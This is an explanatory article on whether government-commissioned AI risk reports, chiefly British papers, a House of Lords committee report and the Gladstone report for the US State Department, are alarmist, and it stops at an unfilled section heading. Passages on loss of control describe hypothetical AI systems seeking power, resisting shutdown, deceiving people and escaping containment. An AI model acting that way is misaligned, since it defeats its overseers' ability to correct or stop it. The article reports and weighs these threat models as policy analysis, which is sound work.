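# The dispute over alarmism in government-commissioned AI risk reports

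## What official AI risk reports are and what it means to call one alarmist

An official AI risk report is an assessment of the dangers of AI that one or more governments wrote, commissioned or mandated. Several have appeared since 2021, most of them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The dangers they cover include weaponization, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Some authors count human extinction among the possible outcomes.

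Critics have called a number of these reports alarmist, but they use the word for several different complaints. One critic may doubt the stated odds of catastrophe, while another accepts the odds but dislikes the proposed law. Evidence that answers the first critic may not answer the second. It also matters whose judgment a report contains, because official reports have very different authors.

### Who writes the reports and who controls the text

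When a ministry writes a report itself, the government is responsible for the wording. Civil servants draft the report, other departments usually comment on it, and a minister or senior official approves publication.

A department can also set a question and a budget and hire a contractor to research and write the report. One example is the 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small American company. It opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect the department's views. Governments give up more control under an expert mandate. For the International AI Safety Report, they nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but independent writers under a scientific chair decide the contents.

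Legislative committees publish reports in their members' names. Staff usually draft the text, the members settle the final version, and the executive branch cannot veto it. State testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ technical staff who test AI models and publish the results. The UK institute is part of a government department, so its findings come from within the state, though a test result is narrower than a statement of policy.

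A government that commissions a report does not necessarily endorse it, because it orders the report before anyone knows what the conclusions will be. In one case from counterterrorism, Congress asked the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, to assess the work of the Department of Homeland Security. According to Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the council's committee spent nearly two years on the assessment and concluded in 2010 that most of the department's risk analyses deserved only low confidence. Congress's request did not commit Congress or the department to agree with the findings. A disclaimer on a commissioned report establishes whose judgment the findings are, but whether they are right depends on the evidence.

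### The charges inside the word

A critic who calls a report alarmist may mean that it puts the probability of catastrophe too high. The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a careful version of this complaint. It argues that an unprecedented level of international concern about existential risk should rest on a correspondingly strong case, and that recent versions of one of the two leading arguments (that advanced AI agents would seek power) are open to challenge. This puts the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. It does not establish that the probability is low, because an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true, and showing that nobody has properly supported an estimate of 5% is not enough to support an estimate of 0.1%.

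Authors can also emphasize the worst case too much without giving it a numerical probability. Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's documents for the likelihood of a terrorist attack and found only adjectives such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent". They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "probability neglect" for when strong emotion fixes people's attention on a bad outcome and they stop asking how likely it is. A risk assessment that left out the worst case would still be defective, and Mueller and Stewart ask for the whole range of threats, each with its likelihood.

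Others accept that AI is dangerous but object that the reports put the wrong danger first. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), talk of catastrophe obscures conflicts that the industry's growth is already causing over electricity, water, labor, copyright and surveillance. The evidence for this is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, cites both the claim that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible and an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read existential-risk narratives became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The experiment suggests that these narratives don't distract individual readers, but it leaves open how they affect research funding or regulators' agendas, where attention may well be scarcer.

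Another charge is that the remedy is out of proportion to the threat. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security began installing full-body scanners in airports, at $1.2 billion a year. Congress's auditors had said that a cost-benefit analysis was important, but Mueller and Stewart could find no sign that anyone had done one. Someone can accept everything in an official account of a threat and still object that the remedy is disproportionate. A remedy can also be criticized as too small. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state legislative committees, faults the reports for treating AI as unavoidable and for reducing a problem like algorithmic bias to a requirement for model risk assessments.

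Critics also often call a report alarmist when they object that government is the wrong body to act, which has nothing to do with exaggeration. Someone may think the danger is grave and near and still expect officials to lack the skill, speed or independence to reduce it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* raises a version of the worry about independence. It claims that casting AI as an unprecedented threat favors the authority of industry insiders over democratic deliberation, and can lead to rules that entrench the companies already in charge.

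### Framing, inflation and securitization

Researchers in communication and security studies have more exact terms than "alarmist" for how an author presents a threat. The broadest is framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. In its example, American journalists using the "cold war" frame identified a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

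Wording alone can change people's decisions. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said the safe option would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die under that option, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it.

Threat framing is the choice of which danger to put first, how to describe it, what to compare it to and what remedy to imply. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos that frame the threat from AI differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development through international agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen treats stagnation and overregulation as the threat and wants technology left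 free. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harm to marginalized communities and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. Three manifestos are a small sample of a large debate, but they show how strongly the choice of danger can shape the proposed remedy. Any account of a risk needs some frame, so finding one in an official report is not evidence of alarmism.

To accuse an author of threat inflation is to claim that they describe a danger as larger, more likely or closer than the evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, measure inflation against the level of concern that a disinterested analysis would justify. Their main example is the Bush administration's certainty, without hard evidence, about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and ties to al-Qaeda. They also report an objection from realist scholars of international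 relations, who hold that most apparent inflation is disagreement over how probable or significant the worst case is. On this view, a leader with poor intelligence about a threat has reason to prepare for the worst, and hindsight makes the estimate look more foolish than it was. The objection matters for AI because there is no agreed disinterested analysis to measure claims against.

Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses "threat inflation" only for knowing exaggeration and "threat emphasis" for sincere alarm meant to prompt action. She concedes that an observer who does not know the speaker's intentions will struggle to tell them apart. On her account, even honest officials may lean toward alarm, because they can suffer much more for putting too few resources into a threat than too many, and few people have a strong incentive to play a threat down. These incentives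 do not always hold, as Mitt Romney suffered politically in 2012 for calling Russia America's greatest geopolitical foe. A known bias toward alarm is a reason to check a warning, but the warning may still be correct.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed the concept of securitization in their 1998 book *Security*. In their theory, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes it, a powerful actor declares that something faces an existential threat and claims the right to use emergency measures outside normal political rules. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move". Securitization succeeds when the relevant audience, whether the public or other elites, accepts both the threat and the measures. Terrorism is the standard example. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year, but after September 2001 governments invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the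 suspension of civil rights.

Securitization theory explains part of how governments have responded to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the US, the EU and China, which describe AI threats in increasingly similar language but govern AI in quite different ways. The paper uses securitization to explain how AI reached the security agenda, and differences between bureaucracies to explain what happened next. The concept also doesn't address whether a threat is real. Some critics of the original theory argue that governments *should* securitize climate change, because ordinary politics has not responded adequately to the danger.

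### A rule for deciding when a warning justifies action

Much of the quarrel over alarmism comes down to a piece of arithmetic that the participants seldom write out. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody takes the proposed measure, *L* the size of the loss, *e* the share of the expected harm that the measure would prevent, and *C* what the measure costs. The rule is to act if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

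Suppose the loss is $1,000 billion, and the measure costs $5 billion and would prevent half of the harm. The break-even probability is *C* / (*e* × *L*) = 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who puts *p* at 0.1% expects a benefit of $0.5 billion, less than the measure costs, and should refuse. Someone who puts it at 5% expects a benefit of $25 billion and should go ahead. Both agree on *L*, so describing the worst case more vividly to the skeptic would not resolve their disagreement.

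The charges against official reports concern different parts of this formula. A critic of the probability disputes *p*. A critic of worst-case thinking objects that a report used the most extreme *L* without multiplying it by *p* or *e*. Those who say the reports address the wrong danger argue that the same money would do more good if spent on some other harm, with its own *p*, *e* and *L*. Complaints about proportion concern *C*. If the measure cost 0.4 instead of 5, the break-even probability would drop to 0.08%, and even the person who puts *p* at 0.1% should accept it. Doubts about government mostly concern *e*. If officials could prevent only 5% of the harm, the expected benefit at *p* = 5% would fall from 25 to 2.5, which is less than the original cost of 5, so the more worried of the two people should also refuse.

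Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system in which the Department of Homeland Security rated a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, and the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale. Because the department added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a target could qualify for protection even if the chance of an attack on it was zero.

Mueller and Stewart restored the multiplication of probability by loss and tested the extra $75 billion a year that the US was spending on domestic security by 2009. They assumed that it removed 45% of the risk, which they considered generous. To pay for itself, the spending would have had to avert 1,667 attacks a year if each did $100 million in damage, or one nuclear explosion in a city every thirty years if the losses were $5 trillion. If the annual probability of a $5 trillion loss is 1%, the benefits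 fall $53 billion a year short of the cost, while at 5% they exceed it by $38 billion.

The economist Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. His baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% over roughly the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that a full year of GDP would remove half of that removable part. With American lives valued at the government's usual $10 million each, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. At a risk of 0.5% the figure is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero. It is also zero if the risk stays at 1% but spending is five times less effective than he assumes, and nobody has measured how effective such spending is.

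The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows *p*. Terrorism has decades of attack records, and insurers stake money on their estimates of the risk. From a typical premium, Mueller and Stewart infer that the chance of terrorists attacking a given property is below one in 30,000 a year. No such record exists for human extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these estimates are opinions. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes huge uncertainty about the parameters but still advises economists not to drop an important problem for lack of data.

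One response is to average the estimates. A person who thinks 0.1% and 5% equally credible in effect holds a probability of 2.55% and, in the worked example, should act. Jones does something similar by drawing his parameters at random millions of times. Spending is zero in a third of the draws but averages 8.1% of GDP across all of them. Skeptics fairly object that averaging lets high guesses dominate, and that guesses are easy to make.

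The formula also handles irreversible losses poorly. It treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10, although a society can recover from losing 10 and may never recover from losing 1,000. That seems to call for extra caution, but if *L* also includes everyone who might ever live, the break-even probability falls toward zero and the rule would require almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that would impose extreme costs on the present generation. They add that governments do not need such reasoning, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline, which gives future people no weight, supports the same conclusion.

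The formula also adds up costs and benefits as if they all fell on one person. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport security delays led enough travelers to drive instead of fly to cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year, harming people who may have had no say in the measure. With AI, the costs and benefits fall differently on the companies that develop it and on everyone else. Suppose a developer would bear only 10 of the 1,000 units of loss. Its break-even probability for the same measure is then 5 / (0.5 × 10), or 100%, so it would make no net gain by paying for the measure even if it were certain that the loss would otherwise occur.

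## The first official warnings and the objection that they distract, 2021 to early 2024

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned the US Congress that the country could fall behind China in AI. Congress had created the commission in a 2018 defense bill. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Several commissioners worked for companies that sell computing to governments, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

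The commissioners feared above all that the United States would move too slowly. They wrote that it "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", and they wanted Washington to start spending billions of dollars immediately. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* says that AI is not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and that the race for it is unlike the race to the moon. The commissioners did also consider what AI might do by itself. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems. Both are in a part called "Defending America in the AI Era", alongside chapters on future defense, intelligence and recruiting technical staff.

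People who see defeat by a rival as the greatest danger usually want more AI, sooner. The British government's 2023 documents started from the dangers of the technology itself and mainly recommended research.

### The British papers and the Bletchley Declaration

The longest of these documents is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023, a week before the government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government called the paper its first on the subject and listed intelligence assessments among the sources. According to a notice at the front, the paper does not represent government policy. The outside experts who commented on it included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such warnings.

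The officials discussed societal harms first, then misuse, then loss of control. The societal harms included false and misleading content, job disruption, and bias in areas such as recruitment, lending and health care. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking and disinformation. They called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because it would deny people the benefits of the technology.

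They heavily qualified their claims about misuse. They judged that current systems added little to the biological and chemical danger, and experts disagreed about how much future ones would add. No study had yet checked whether an AI model helped an attacker more than a web search did. They expected AI to make cyberattacks faster and more numerous, but they thought the models of 2023 were of limited help to hackers because those models often gave wrong or useless answers.

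The officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective, until so much of the economy depends on it that taking control back becomes very difficult. AI systems might also work to reduce human control themselves. A system would have to be disposed to do this, either because someone instructed it to or because more influence would serve an unintended goal it had. It would also have to be able to overcome people's countermeasures. The officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as lying consistently in simple deception games, but did not think these were enough to create a significant risk. A catastrophe would also require AI systems to gain some control over, for example, military or financial systems.

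They called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Their discussion of it did not use the word "extinction", and at its strongest reported that many experts thought loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic". They added that many other experts thought it very unlikely.

The paper's longest forecasts concern capability. The officials cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 above 10%, and noted that people had criticized the surveys. They also reported that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years. They never estimated the probability of the harm itself, which is the *p* used in a decision rule.

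The UK government published two annexes alongside the main paper. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which also carries a notice that it is not policy, the Government Office for Science expected a few well-funded companies to keep building more capable models, while less capable open-source models also improved. Annex B looked only as far as 2025. According to the summary reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023), it predicted that generative AI would significantly increase risks to safety and security by then, mostly by amplifying existing ones.

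The technology journalist Chambers reported that representatives of 28 countries signed a declaration at the summit, acknowledging a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and with human rights and inclusive growth. The signatories described loss of control in milder words than the discussion paper had. They asked companies to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". They did not mention extinction or say when the danger might arise. Misuse was also the subject of the first roundtable in the chairs' summaries, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

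The texts therefore give critics little ground for saying that officials ignored bias or jobs. Critics have a better case against the scope. The discussion paper covered only general-purpose models and expressly excluded powerful systems that do one kind of task. Much of the technology behind current complaints, such as face recognition or automated credit scoring, does one kind of task, and a summit on frontier AI would tend to leave it off the agenda. The paper did mention medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients and recommendation systems that increase the consumption of extremist content, but as evidence that people were already handing control to misaligned AI.

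### The distraction objection

The officials noted in the discussion paper that some experts thought a focus on loss of control distracted from present harms, which was the main objection to their work. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had recorded the same worry a year earlier. One expert interviewed for it said that the vivid thought experiments in popular books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

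A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. A week later, a *Washington Post* article on students and the "AI apocalypse" described the danger as purely hypothetical and quoted critics who thought that those warning of it were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, complained that the Bletchley summit's agenda reflected a narrow idea of AI risk that big technology companies had largely shaped.

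These critics claim that talk of extinction takes attention or money away from bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss, and that those harms deserve the attention more. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Experiments can test only the first, because the second is a value judgment.

If talk of extinction causes people to neglect present harms, it must do so through some mechanism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out several suggested mechanisms as premises and tests them. One is that warnings of extinction feed hype about AI and attract investment. The paper considers it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that the resulting rush to build more powerful models made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract money, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

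Another suggested mechanism for the distraction is the prominence of technology executives in the debate. The paper concedes more here, accepting that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead could well divert attention from current harms. However, it questions whether existential-risk talk made them prominent. It adds that companies have their own reason to worry about immediate harms, which damage their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements restricting what people may say appear to cover all kinds of harm. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the industry invented the danger to divert attention. It is less useful for judging a government, because ministers can neglect a problem even when no company is trying to distract them.

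*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Calling a risk hypothetical lowers its probability, *p*, but does not make the expected loss small, because that is *p* multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. This shows that the editors dismissed the danger too quickly, but not how officials should divide their limited time, since the same reasoning applies to pandemics, nuclear war and many other risks.

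Another reply is that the two sets of harms do not compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods leave people unable to agree on basic facts, a country may handle its next pandemic or military crisis badly. Work on disinformation would then reduce both kinds of harm. The paper presents this as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the general case in its title. The British officials similarly wrote in their conclusion that the risks can interact with and amplify each other. The argument is strongest for disinformation and cyberattacks. It is harder to see how a biased hiring system adds to the risk of extinction, and someone concerned mainly with hiring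 may get little from a program that funds work on present harms only where they affect distant ones.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to both sides on behalf of the global South. It accepts that governments should not dismiss existential risk entirely, but asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries rank that risk first. It also finds the usual lists of immediate harms inadequate. One of its examples is Kenya, which went through "misinformation wars" before large language models existed.

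Others complained that fear of extinction distracted from the *benefits* of AI. Woollacott's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* quotes Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who called the British emphasis on existential risk "expedient but misguided" and suggested that future summits might focus on speeding up innovation and adoption. This is nearly the reverse of what *Nature*'s editors wanted, but both groups could demand that ministers talk less about extinction. A parliamentary committee soon combined the two complaints.

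### What the House of Lords committee concluded

On 2 February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee's 13 members had heard 41 expert witnesses. They praised the Bletchley summit but concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more support for business and universities and more deliberate attention to near-term risks.

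The committee distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk and reached very different conclusions about the two. It followed the government's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, a threshold far below extinction. The committee judged such events unlikely within three years but would not rule them out, especially as more capable models appeared and openly available ones spread. Its examples were a terrorist group using a model to help make and release a pathogen, software that carries out cyberattacks and improves itself, and the sudden failure of a model connected to the power or water supply.

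The committee found "no cause for panic" but was troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told members that such indicators were well understood for pandemics but did not yet exist for AI. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the new AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe as an immediate priority. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because it thought relying on the voluntary commitments of a few firms was naïve.

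The committee defined existential risk as a global threat to human life. In its summary, it called concerns about this risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It was more careful in the body of the report, where it put the likelihood above zero and described it as a "remote chance". It thought it almost certain that no such event would occur within three years and highly likely that none would within a decade, but said the government still had a duty to monitor the possibility.

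The witnesses had disagreed about this. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought these models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than twenty years to add what was missing.

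The committee never said which estimate it thought too high, so it is hard to tell how much exaggeration it had found. Its wording is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction within a decade, roughly the risk at which the economist Jones found heavy spending on prevention worthwhile. Someone who had claimed 1% might therefore already agree with the committee, while someone who had claimed 20% would have to lower their estimate a lot.

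The members expected the harms of the next three years to come mainly from people using AI to do familiar things more cheaply. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically works against disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The committee listed cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation as the most immediate security risks. It rated their likely impact between minor and moderate, which on the register's scale means at most 200 deaths. It treated bias separately and warned that rushing to adopt language models before adequate safeguards existed could deepen inequality. It expected some disruption to jobs but considered sudden mass unemployment across the economy implausible.

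### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who were in the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities. They registered their plans in advance, which limits the scope for picking a favorable analysis afterward. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then measured how concerned people were about different dangers.

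Participants who read headlines warning of extinction became more worried about catastrophe, but they did not report less concern about harms such as bias, as they should have if such warnings distract people. They were much more worried about the immediate harms than about existential ones to begin with, so the lack of a decline cannot be explained by concern that was already at the bottom of the scale.

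The large sample also makes the null result more informative. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people. The standard error of a difference between two groups would then be √(2/1,200), or about 0.04 standard deviations, and the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions of survey research. The experiments would probably have detected a fall in concern much larger than this, but they could have missed a very small one.

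However, reading a few headlines is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. Survey participants can also give both dangers the highest score, while a minister has to divide limited time between biological weapons and benefit fraud. The results would have been more relevant to governments if participants had also had to divide a fixed budget or choose which of two bills Parliament should debate first. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

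*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, gives some further reason to doubt that extinction dominates public attention. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the extinction story and their own lives. The test measured which messages move people, but unlike the Zurich experiments, it did not measure whether one worry displaces another. Still, if extinction moves the public least, it probably doesn't draw much support away from campaigns on jobs or children. Officials who prioritize extinction would also have trouble explaining this as a response to public demand.

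### Money and ministers' attention

The claim that warnings of extinction distract governments needs evidence about budgets, staff and agendas. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee collected some of this evidence for Britain in 2023. In March the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, and in April gave it £100 million to accelerate national AI capability and encourage adoption of safe models. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it on AI's growth and use since 2019. In September it renamed the taskforce to stress risk at the frontier of AI and gave it an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. In the same week it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. After the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while the work on public-sector adoption and national capability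 stayed in the ministry.

The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £100 million over its first two financial years. The committee's report also mentions a government competition to make AI fairer, with a budget of £400,000. That is a thousandth of the institute's funding, but the two sums pay for different things. About 87% of the institute's first annual budget of £35.5 million was capital spending, and the fairness competition was only one of several programs. In June 2023, for instance, the government announced £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI.

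Witnesses disagreed about what the changes meant. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and was letting earlier plans slip, especially on skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors. McLean replied that the work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, admitted that the tone had shifted back and forth between innovation and risk, but attributed the end of the two advisory bodies to a need for agility.

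This record supports Castro and Omaar's version of the objection more than *Nature*'s. The government announced money for building up British AI and, within seven months, turned the organization that held it into a safety institute. The committee's timeline doesn't show officials taking money from work on bias, fraud or surveillance. The closest case is the loss of the data ethics board, but even that is ambiguous because the government had set up the board's center to find ways of getting the most benefit from data and AI.

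A proper test would compare spending on present harms with what it would have been if nobody had warned of extinction. Researchers might approximate this by comparing similar governments that gave such warnings different weight, or by tracing how a research council's grants changed after 2023. They should also look at total spending, because if fear of catastrophe brings new money into AI safety, the share that goes to work on bias can fall while the amount rises.

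Some of the new money could address both concerns. Sam Cannicott, an official at the science ministry, told the committee that the AI Safety Institute (since renamed) would examine societal harms and bring in professional ethicists. The committee wanted a firmer commitment. It asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the institute and to list societal risks alongside security threats in a public register.

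## The report commissioned by the US State Department, 2024

On 26 February 2024, Gladstone AI, a company of four people, gave the US State Department an assessment of the routes to catastrophe from advanced AI. The House of Lords committee had asked for an assessment of this kind about three weeks earlier. In the report, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued that advanced AI was creating dangers comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. They wanted the US government to license AI development, to be able to halt it in an emergency, and to seek an international agreement on its limits.

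### Origin and method

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had founded several AI companies. They explained in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that the language model GPT-3 convinced them in 2020 that larger models would keep getting more capable, and that they left their company to study the risks. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they began briefing the US government in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team or department was responsible for them.

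Late that year the brothers found an office that accepted the responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list. An office of this kind is likely to ask how a dangerous technology spreads and who might acquire it, and those questions recur throughout the report.

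Sources differ on when the State Department commissioned the report. Gladstone's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* gives November. According to Time, the bureau invited bids in October and commissioned the work in November under a $250,000 contract, which explains the difference. The invitation appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, which called for an assessment of both intentional and accidental harm from advanced AI. If so, the department had asked about risks close to weaponization and loss of control before the research began.

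Gladstone called its work the first assessment of its kind, but the department had a related study under way. In October 2022 it had also asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, how AI would affect arms control. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) describes the board's 68-page report, published in November 2023. The board thought AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear programs but would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop.

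Harris and colleagues worked on their report for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people. These included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of large cloud companies and AI safety organizations, security and computing experts, and people at the leading AI companies, some of whom they approached informally. They heard opinions that the companies had not published, but they did not survey a representative sample, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common those opinions were.

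### The argument for intervention

The report's argument begins with competition between frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the report, all of these labs had openly said that they intended or expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade or sooner. The report defines AGI as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant domain, and it expects the first company to build one to take most of the economic rewards. It argues that each lab therefore had a strong reason to build larger systems quickly, and little immediate reason to pay for safety or security measures that brought in no money.

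Poor security connects this race to weaponization, because someone could steal an advanced model from an American company and use it against the United States. The authors were concerned about AI that could design or carry out biological, chemical and cyber attacks, run disinformation campaigns or control swarms of robots. According to VentureBeat's summary of the report, no AI system could yet fully carry out such attacks, but there were early signs of progress. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan's story for CNN, quotes a hypothetical example from a companion document, in which a user types a one-line order to crash the North American electric grid untraceably and the system responds well enough to cause a catastrophe.

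Loss of control can happen without a thief or an attacker. Like the British officials, the report's authors thought that an AI system with an unintended goal might seek power to achieve it. A very capable system of this kind would tend to resist being shut down, since it could not achieve its goal once switched off. It might also deceive people and try to control its surroundings, and at some level of ability it might escape every attempt to contain it. According to *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a section-by-section reading of the full document, the report's authors acknowledged that there was no direct evidence either way about the degree of this risk and that they had to rely on theory.

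Proliferation makes both dangers worse, because each additional group with an advanced model might misuse it or lose control of it. The authors worried especially about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users could cheaply remove the safeguards. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that if someone adapts such a model as a weapon, "you can't take it back". Chips and the ability to manufacture them are similarly hard to recover once they have spread.

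The authors concluded from these steps that there was "a clear and urgent need for the U.S. government to intervene". They did not trust the companies to solve the problem while competition rewarded speed, and they thought AI was advancing so fast that ordinary policymaking might not keep up.

The report acknowledges that the timing and degree of the risk are highly uncertain, and it collects other people's estimates. Its authors also privately asked experts at the leading labs how likely it was that an AI incident in 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". Egan reports that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and that the authors warned these estimates were informal and probably biased. The question set no minimum size for the harm, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had very different events in mind.

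In terms of the decision rule, the authors treated the loss *L* as extreme and possibly irreversible and the probability *p* as unknown. They therefore concluded that policy needed "a wide margin of safety", with several overlapping controls in case one failed, which is the "defense in depth" of the title. They also considered the cost *C*, warning that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness, and that rules could do harm if AGI took longer to arrive than expected.

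Harris and colleagues also anticipated several objections. Mowshowitz recounts that they conceded regulation might slow American companies down, but argued that strict cybersecurity would help those companies by keeping their models from foreign competitors. They also addressed the complaint, familiar from Britain, that catastrophic risk would divert attention from other harms, and replied that governments should address both. They acknowledged that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, considered the risk of extinction very low, but said many other mainstream researchers disagreed.

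### The five lines of effort

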